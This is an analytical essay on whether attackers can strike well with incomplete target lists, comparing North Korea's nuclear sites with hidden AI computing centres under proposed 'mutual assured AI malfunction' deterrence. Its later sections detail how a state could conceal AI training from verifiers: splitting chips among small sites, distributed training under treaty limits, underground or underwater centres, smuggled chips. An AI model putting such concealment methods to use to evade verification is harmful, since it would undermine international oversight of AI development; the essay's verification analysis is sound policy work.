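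In early 2018 American newspapers reported that some officials were considering a "bloody nose" strike, a small attack meant to frighten North Korea without starting a war. Senator Martin Heinrich warned in *Heinrich Raises Serious Concerns Over Reports Of Preemptive “Bloody Nose” Strategy* that retaliation would cause mass casualties in virtually every scenario. In the Washington Post that January, Victor Cha of CSIS argued that supporters of the strike thought Kim too reckless to be deterred from using his weapons, yet relied on deterrence to stop him from responding to the attack.

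That objection applies to people who want to strike because they think Kim is irrational, but not to those who fear that North Korea will sell bomb material or use its arsenal to bully South Korea, since a cautious leader might do either. But even a cautious Kim might not be able to tell that the attack was limited. He would see aircraft hitting the weapons that protect him and would have minutes to decide whether an attempt to overthrow him had begun. Jouas expected North Korea to treat such an attack as a threat to its existence. Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to use, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a country that has them would respond.

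North Korea could do great damage without using nuclear weapons. According to The Japan Times, the Congressional Research Service estimated in October 2017 that between 30,000 and 300,000 people would die in the first days of fighting even if the North used only conventional munitions. Government Executive's *Senator to Donald Trump* (2017) describes expert estimates ranging from thousands to millions. These ranges are too wide to plan with, but most of the deaths in the conventional cases would come from artillery and rockets, which are not on the nuclear target list and would remain a danger even if that list were complete.

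### Whether the harm would exceed the gain

Refusing to act on incomplete knowledge can also be a mistake, particularly while the arsenal is growing. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official during the invasion of Iraq, used this argument to defend the 2026 attack on Iran. According to the summary above Feith (2026), *‘Was Iran an imminent threat?’*, a president's duty is to decide when a risk has become too dangerous, without waiting for "perfect certainty". Dumont's standard of complete certainty is vulnerable to this criticism because no government meets it for any serious decision.

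The comparison differs from the one Feith had to make about Iran because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without a strike North Korea has a 5 per cent chance of using them over the next ten years, that a strike would halve this chance, and that the strike itself has a 10 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear reply. If both attacks would kill the same number of people, the strike would on average cause four times as many deaths as it prevented. For the strike to break even, the risk without it would have to be 20 per cent, or a later attack would have to be four times as deadly as the reply to a strike.

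Supporters of a strike can fairly reply that a later attack might be much deadlier. At VERTIC's full-capacity estimate, an arsenal of 60 warheads could roughly triple in ten years. But deaths rise more slowly than the number of warheads once the largest cities have been hit. Gallego and Lieu cite an estimate of up to 2.1 million deaths from attacks on Seoul and Tokyo with the arsenal North Korea was thought to have in 2017, so the danger was already very large. The figures above also leave out deaths from conventional weapons, which would count against the strike.

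Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely North Korea is to use its weapons if nobody attacks it. It has not used them in the 20 years since its first test, which is some reason to favour waiting, though a crisis or an accident could still lead to their use. Better intelligence on hidden sites could make a strike less dangerous, but it would not show how dangerous it is to wait.

### How much each aim requires

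The argument for restraint is strongest against a disarming strike. Other aims need shorter lists.

| Aim | What the attacker must locate | How complete the list must be | What happens if a site is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm | Every usable warhead, or the launcher or exit it depends on | Practically complete | North Korea can reply with what is left |
| Delay | Enrichment plants, reactor, reprocessing plant, key factories | Most of the production capacity | The missing plant keeps producing |
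| Limit damage in a war that has already begun | As many ready launchers as possible | Any share helps | The missed launcher fires, as it would have anyway |
| Punish | One place the government values | One correct identification | Nothing, if the chosen site is the right one |
| Coerce | Several valued places, some left unharmed as a threat | Enough to make further attacks believable | North Korea keeps an alternative and can refuse |

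A strike meant to delay the programme can succeed with a target list too incomplete for a disarming strike. Lewis and Lair's figures for the known enrichment halls come to about 317 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If an unlocated plant the size of Kangson's main hall produced another 73 kg a year, destroying the known halls would still remove about 81 per cent of capacity. If North Korea took three years to rebuild them, it would lose up to 950 kg of production, enough for about 34 weapons by the IAEA's figure for the material needed per weapon.

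But the existing warheads would survive such a strike, and North Korea's leaders might not believe that it was only about centrifuges. William Perry faced a similar problem as defence secretary in 1994, when the known plutonium plants were all at Yongbyon and the target list was adequate. He later wrote that he had been highly confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity, but feared that the strike might start a war by provoking a North Korean attack across the border.

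If North Korea were about to launch, or had already launched, a partial strike could be better than none, because every missile destroyed would be one fewer to intercept. Incomplete knowledge is a reason not to start a war, but a much weaker reason to hold back once one is under way. It is hard to know that a launch is coming, because launchers leaving their tunnels might be preparing to fire, to exercise or to hide. A government that struck after misreading them would start a war.

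An attacker that wanted only to punish North Korea, say for a nuclear test or an attack on a ship, could strike one known plant and ignore the rest. It would still need to be right about that plant. A strike on Kumchang-ri in 1998 would have been a mistake, because the suspected reactor there did not exist.

Coercion works differently, because it depends on what North Korea believes the attacker knows. Partial knowledge can be an advantage, since Kim cannot be sure which sites are on the American list and might give up a hidden plant that nobody had located. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote much of the theory of such bargaining, pointed out that a threat also needs an assurance that the other side will be spared if it complies, and that the other side must believe it.

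The threat weakens when North Korea asks for proof. To show that it knows about a launcher or a warhead store, the United States would have to reveal the location, and North Korea could then move the weapons. Centrifuge plants and reactors are harder to move, so threats based on partial knowledge should work better against them than against weapons.

The two main episodes fit this, though they differed in other ways. In 1994 the United States was considering an attack on a reactor whose location was well known, and within months North Korea froze it. In 2002 James Kelly demanded an end to an enrichment programme without naming a plant, and the freeze collapsed. The United States had offered far more in 1994, which may matter more than how well it knew the site.

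In a 2026 letter published by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lawmakers again asked officials about aims, this time for the Iran war. They asked for its objectives, the conditions for success, and whether it would need American ground troops. Officials need to state the aim of a war before anyone can judge whether a target list is good enough.

### The pressure to move or use weapons

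The analysis so far rests on the assumption that the target list stays fixed while the attacker decides. But North Korea can respond if it fears its sites have been found, and some of its responses would make a war more dangerous.

North Korea's easiest countermeasure would be to spread its warheads out. If most of them are in one guarded store, as American intelligence reportedly believed in 2017, moving them to the missile units would protect them from a single attack. But more officers would then have control of them and they would travel on more roads, increasing the risk of theft, accident or unauthorised launch. South Korea might also see the movement as preparation for an attack, which its Kill Chain plan is meant to pre-empt.

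A leader who fears that an attack will kill him can also delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in advance, in case an attack cut them off from Washington. North Korea's parliament passed a law with a similar provision on 8 September 2022. The leader normally has sole command of the nuclear forces, but if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided beforehand.

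The law also lists the conditions for nuclear use, including a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, and a deadly attack on important strategic targets. In both cases, North Korea need only judge that the attack is imminent. A raid on the enrichment plants could meet the second condition, even if the attacker only wanted to delay production.

Outsiders do not know whether the army has arrangements to carry out the automatic strike. Kim may never have given any officer that power, since it could be used against him, and he could publish the law without doing so. The law may be meant mainly to deter foreign governments from trying to kill him. But an attacker could not safely treat it as a bluff. Attacking the leadership would therefore be a poor way for an attacker to compensate for warheads it had missed, because success might trigger the launch it was trying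 to prevent. The killing of Iran's Supreme Leader in the 2026 war must have given North Korea more reason to make such arrangements.

The most dangerous response would be to fire first. If Kim believed an attack was coming and would destroy nearly everything, he might use his weapons while he still had them. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2017 that North Korea might strike American bases in Japan or South Korea first, possibly with nuclear weapons, to deter military action. Schelling described how such fear can reinforce itself, as each side considers striking because it suspects the other is about to.

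Firing first would still be a desperate choice, since it would make an American counter-attack almost certain. Waiting would be better for Kim unless he was nearly sure the attack was coming. Spreading out the warheads is much less dangerous for him and lets him decide later whether to fire, so it is the more likely response to a threat he takes seriously.

In September 2017, Trump threatened to "totally destroy" North Korea if it forced the United States to defend itself or its allies. Dunford told senators later that month that the posture of North Korean forces had not changed, and Dumont repeated this in October, as Global News' *U.S. would have to invade North Korea to destroy its nuclear program* (2017) noted. The threats had apparently not caused a visible dispersal of launchers or troops. North Korea may not have expected an attack, or may have thought its weapons were safe where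 they were. It could also have moved warheads unnoticed, since American forces can watch launchers and troops much more easily than a few lorries leaving a tunnel.

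## Finding hidden AI computing centres

Some strategists want governments to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task, by threatening to disable any such project. A government making that threat would need a list of targets, which would be buildings full of computer chips. The largest are far easier to find than centrifuge plants, but small ones are hard to find, and the outside of a building reveals little about what its owner is computing.

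### The threat to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It could damage the rival's equipment or spoil its training run, the long calculation on thousands of chips that produces an AI model. They called this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the proposal as covering both cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

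In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work. He wrote in Time magazine that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that such threats rest on the assumption that outsiders can see AI progress reach some dangerous level and interrupt it there, before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

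Critics of MAIM doubt the first half of that assumption. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. A rival could count every chip in a country and still miss a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the parallel with nuclear deterrence, partly because it is unclear which step in AI development would count as crossing a red line. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on covert sabotage, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if laboratories learned to resist it, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

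Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that even without a doctrine of deterrence, capable states would probably threaten sabotage if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. They think the useful question is how to make that impulse less dangerous. The original proposal had suggested clear steps of escalation, computing centres far from cities, and openness about what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a good answer to people who think the doctrine reckless. It answers the objection about observation less well, since a frightened government might want to sabotage a project without knowing where it is. Openness would help only with the centres that the rival chose to open.

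### Power, heat and other signs

Researchers usually measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia put on sale in 2022. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each, including a share of the server around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, published by a research institute that tracks the AI industry, gives factors for the rest of the centre:

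1. Chips and servers: 100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW.
2. Adding network and other computing equipment: 130 × 1.14 = 148 MW.
3. Adding cooling and power losses: 148 × 1.2 for the most efficient operators, or 148 × 1.4 for others, which gives 178 to 207 MW at peak.

The main hall at Kangson has 3,936 centrifuges. At 200 watts each, the power a Pakistani P-2 uses, they draw about 0.8 MW. The computing centre needs more than 200 times as much power.

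| | Centrifuge hall, about 4,000 machines | Computing centre, 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.8 MW | 178–207 MW |
| Heat | 0.8 MW | 178–207 MW, seven or eight times that of the Yongbyon reactor |
| Floor area | 2,230 m² at Kangson | About 20,000 m² |
| Construction | Fits inside an existing workshop | New halls, a substation, rows of generators and cooling units |
| Equipment | Steel, aluminium, magnets, bearings | Chips from a handful of factories |
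| Cost | Tens of millions of dollars, by Kemp's low estimate | About $5.6 billion |
| Staff | Specialists on site to keep the cascades running | Technicians on site; researchers can work anywhere |

The cost of the computing centre is based on Epoch AI's rule of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. The floor area is scaled up from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which puts a centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 2,000 square metres. Such a centre is slightly smaller than Kangson's main hall but draws about 10 MW, more than ten times as much power as the hall. An analyst could confuse the two buildings by size alone, but could tell them apart by their cooling equipment.

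The supply chain differs just as much. Kemp argued that almost any state may now be able to build basic centrifuges. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and three companies produce the fast memory the processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new AI chips before anyone could hide them. China is building up its own production, though, and an outside government could not inspect it without China's consent.

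The power signature of a given amount of computing also shrinks over time. According to the MIRI report, chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips five and a half years newer than the H100, sold around 2028, would do the work of 100,000 H100s on 10 MW. The biggest centres will probably keep growing, because developers use the efficiency gains to do more computing. But a rival worried about a fixed level of capability would have to look for smaller and smaller buildings.

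### What satellite trackers find

Epoch AI recognises a large AI centre by its cooling units with fans on top, row of backup generators, and substation, which warehouses and factories seldom have together. It can then estimate the centre's power from the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it calculated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow listed in the site's permit converts to about 212 MW. Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once wrongly calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken the type of cooling.

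Epoch AI usually learns of a centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media or its own earlier research, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched free satellite images of the county for cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon centre in Indiana. Analysts likewise recognised the new Yongbyon plant by its likeness to Kangson. An owner who avoided publicity and changed the design would defeat both parts of this method.

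On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. In September it had covered 44 per cent with 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. Most of the rest is not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States, where permits are easy to read. But it has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI centre in the world. The database's coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many centres a government agency could find if it looked for all of them.

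Its methods have blind spots. Centres under 100 MW can be hard to find, and many of them together could provide a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become impractical as chips get hotter. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an extra check on published lists of data centres, which vary in quality.

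Thermal images could show whether a finished building is in use. The British company Satellite Vu advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, far sharper than the Landsat images of Yongbyon. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it says these images reveal a centre starting up days or weeks before any announcement. This is a sales claim, but 200 MW of heat would be hard to miss with such a sensor.

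### Smaller sites

A government that wanted to hide 100,000 chips would do better to split them up. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs fade:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a centre needs tall cooling towers on the ground. Among American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres, only 3 per cent have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building is odd.
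- At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller computing centres. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

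Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10,000 chips on a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and none of the owners was trying to hide their centre. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge both weaknesses. They think that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and also that a determined state might hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

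A state could split 100,000 chips among twenty sites of 5,000, each site drawing 9 or 10 MW, which is about the limit below which Clymer's program failed. If each site had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery (an invented figure), the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent, but the average number found would be only two. Under a treaty, one discovery might be enough, because it would prove cheating and justify inspections everywhere else. An attacker would, on average, locate only a tenth of the hidden chips and would not know where to look for the rest.

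### Training spread over many sites

Chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in the same building. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and combine their results over slower links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies the growing success of this decentralised training as a problem for anyone relying on satellites and inspections.

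MIRI's governance team studied an extreme version of this problem. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Verifiers would look for undeclared clusters using their heat and electricity data, which governments share more readily than other intelligence, and would then send inspectors. But a cheat could keep every group of chips under the limit and link thousands of groups over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports, based on a simulation, that this would have been feasible under the treaty's original wording. The team has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, which would nearly double the cheat's costs and force it to run five times as many sites.

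MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. The reasoning is sound for a network that large. If each of 20,000 sites had a one in 10,000 chance of exposure in a year, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one being exposed that year. The simulation's results are less certain, because it extends published results to scales that nobody has tried.

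The estimate also covers only a cheat who keeps every site below the registration limit. A state willing to leave larger sites unregistered could use the twenty sites of 5,000 chips instead, so far fewer people would know the secret and AI training would be much easier.

### Underground and underwater sites

An underground centre of 100,000 H100s would still have to get rid of 180 MW of heat. Doing that with river water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 4.3 cubic metres of water a second, so the centre would need a sizeable river or a large set of cooling towers above ground. Dams and a pipeline were among the signs that misled analysts at Kumchang-ri, but they would be much better evidence of a computing centre this size. A site of 5,000 chips would need only about 215 litres a second.

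The owner of a hidden computing centre would also have to supply its electricity. The MIRI report notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with naval reactors might generate the power covertly. Sensors that detect underground digging may not be able to tell a computing centre from any other tunnel, a problem already seen in North Korea.

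Putting a data centre under the sea would solve the cooling problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists underwater data centres among those that inspectors and satellites would struggle to find. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train the most advanced models. A centre with a few thousand chips would be easier to build. The paper also reports that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater centres would be to detect, and it considers detection by heat, sound and sight.

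### Known buildings with unknown uses

Failing to find a centre and not knowing what a known centre is used for are different problems for an attacker. The easiest place to hide a forbidden training run may be an ordinary commercial data centre whose location is public. It would already have the power, cooling and staff, and from above it would look much the same as when it was running AI models for customers. Epoch AI often cannot find out who uses a centre it has measured, or how much of it they use, because companies keep their rental agreements secret.

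Inspectors could check a computing centre with its owner's consent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes putting devices on every cable in and out of a centre to record a short code (a hash) for all the data that passes. An auditor could later ask for the data behind any code and have a separate facility check it without exposing trade secrets. A special gateway would block covert ways of getting results past the devices. Nobody could install this equipment in secret, so it would suit a treaty but would not help a government planning an attack.

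Companies that operate data centres are another source of information about what happens inside them. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and made an initial estimate, from public data, that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. This would give Washington some legal leverage that Beijing lacks over what happens in those centres, but the rest include the Chinese-run sites that an American government would worry about most.

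Foreign sites combine the two problems. Chinese subsidiaries have been buying chips in Southeast Asia, where orders surged in the year to June 2026, according to FDD (2026). New guidance from the US Commerce Department let firms that had bought restricted chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is reportedly the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. It bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Nvidia said it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they should be, running a cloud service that the export rules allow (Tom's Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025).

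Nvidia has a commercial interest in that answer, since Megaspeed is a large customer. But even if Nvidia is right about where the chips are, their location does not show who rents them. An attacker who believed that a rival was secretly renting such a site would have to bomb a third country to act on that belief.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from the fire sprinklers. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain centre because it supported American military and intelligence work, but published no proof that it did. Commercial data centres are large and unfortified, and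 the attack suggests that destroying one at a known location would not require the kind of bombs used at Fordow.

### Chips missing from the records

Sales records are the best protection against hidden centres, but smuggling makes them less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and more than twice the nearly 300,000 documented in indictments and press investigations.

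Tracing chips through individual shipments is laborious. C4ADS identified 50 exports of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 500 chips.

Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres, because most of the Chinese buyers who evaded American sales rules had no reason to hide the buildings from satellites as well. If all 660,000 chips were H100s, their servers alone would draw about 860 MW. As with North Korea's aluminium tubes, the purchases show that the equipment exists but not where it is.

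Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think records would account for most of the rest and leave about a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need more than a gigawatt of power.

A treaty might greatly reduce the hidden share. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control all AI chips. The group estimated that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range and a median of 1.5 million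 H100-equivalents, about 0.75 per cent of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for early 2029.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, uses 1.5 per cent, slightly above the top of that range. It reports that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous runaway improvement in AI. The forecasters say that their team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that the agreement slows the spread of the better methods a small hidden project would depend on.

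### What a hidden share could still do

Suppose a country has computing capacity equal to 2 million H100s, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates, and hides part of it. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second. The times below are how long the hidden chips would take to reach two of the proposed limits if they could all work together and averaged 30 per cent of that speed, an illustrative figure.

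| Share hidden | H100s hidden | Power for servers | Sites of 5,000 chips | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 30,000 | 39 MW | 6 | 13 days | 3.6 years |
| 10 per cent | 200,000 | 260 MW | 40 | 2 days | 6 months |
| 33 per cent | 660,000 | 860 MW | 132 | 14 hours | 2 months |

The choice of limit matters more than the share of chips hidden. A cheat who hid 1.5 per cent of the chips, or 30,000, could exceed the lower limit in a fortnight. A run past the higher limit would be almost useless to them, because the hardware would be outdated before the run finished.

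Suppose that in the middle case an attacker has found the other 90 per cent of the chips and destroys 95 per cent of those. About 290,000 H100s survive, or 14.5 per cent of the stock, and more than two-thirds of them are the hidden ones. A run of 10²⁷ calculations, which would have taken the whole stock 20 days, would take the surviving chips about four and a half months. The country could still complete it, but would have about a seventh of its original computing power until it bought or made new chips.

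This might be enough for an attacker that only wanted to stay ahead, because its own centres would still be running. As with a strike meant to delay enrichment, missing some sites would make the attack less effective but would not defeat its purpose. An attacker that wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous system would need a nearly complete list, as it would for a disarming strike. Even with a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of the 40 hidden sites, the chance of getting them all would be about 13 per cent.

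Destroying chips also does not undo earlier training. A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, which fit on storage devices that a person can carry. If a developer has copied the weights to another city, destroying the centre where the model was trained will not eliminate it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small hidden stock could keep it in use. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes to prevent copying by slowing the network links of guarded centres until sending the weights out would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built centres with one-way data links to protect models from theft by the most capable states, which suggests that models are vulnerable without such measures.

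The staff would survive too. Iraq's scientists came through the 1991 bombing almost unharmed, and AI researchers need not be near their chips. They would remember which methods had worked. An attack might therefore delay the next model by months or years but leave the rival with its latest one and most of what it had learned in making it.

### How far the North Korean comparison goes

Large AI computing centres, like large nuclear sites, are easier to find than small ones. If a year of looking for a 200 MW centre turns up nothing, that is strong evidence that none exists, much like a failed search for a reactor. Failing to find a centre of 5,000 chips is weak evidence, about as weak as failing to find a centrifuge hall. In either case, an attacker who treats a failed search as proof risks missing a hidden site.

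The comparison with North Korea is weaker when it comes to identifying what a site is used for. A centrifuge plant has only a few plausible purposes, and most of the argument about Kangson ended once the photographs of it appeared. A photograph from inside a computing centre would show racks of chips that could be training a superintelligence or recommending films, and the owner could switch between the two in hours with no change visible to satellites. The best evidence would come from the company's engineers, records or network, so spies and hackers would matter more than they have in North Korea.

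Timing also matters more in a strike on an AI training run than in one on an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant adds to the stock of bomb material every day, so a strike in any year prevents some later production. A strike on a training run achieves most if it comes before the run is finished and the weights have spread. The attacker would therefore have to know how far the work had got, and MAIM's critics have their strongest argument on this point. It could strike early to be safe, but it might then be attacking a project that would never have become dangerous.

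The United States and China would also risk far more by attacking each other's computing centres than an attacker would by striking North Korea, which has a few dozen nuclear warheads. Either could retaliate with nuclear weapons or by attacking the other's centres. American centres would be easy to find, since they make up most of Epoch AI's public database.

Lists of computing centres that governments exchange under an agreement would help with both verification and targeting. Advocates of MAIM want this openness because a rival that can see a project has less reason to assume the worst about it. But after the bombing of Iran's declared sites, a government might leave its most important centre off the list.
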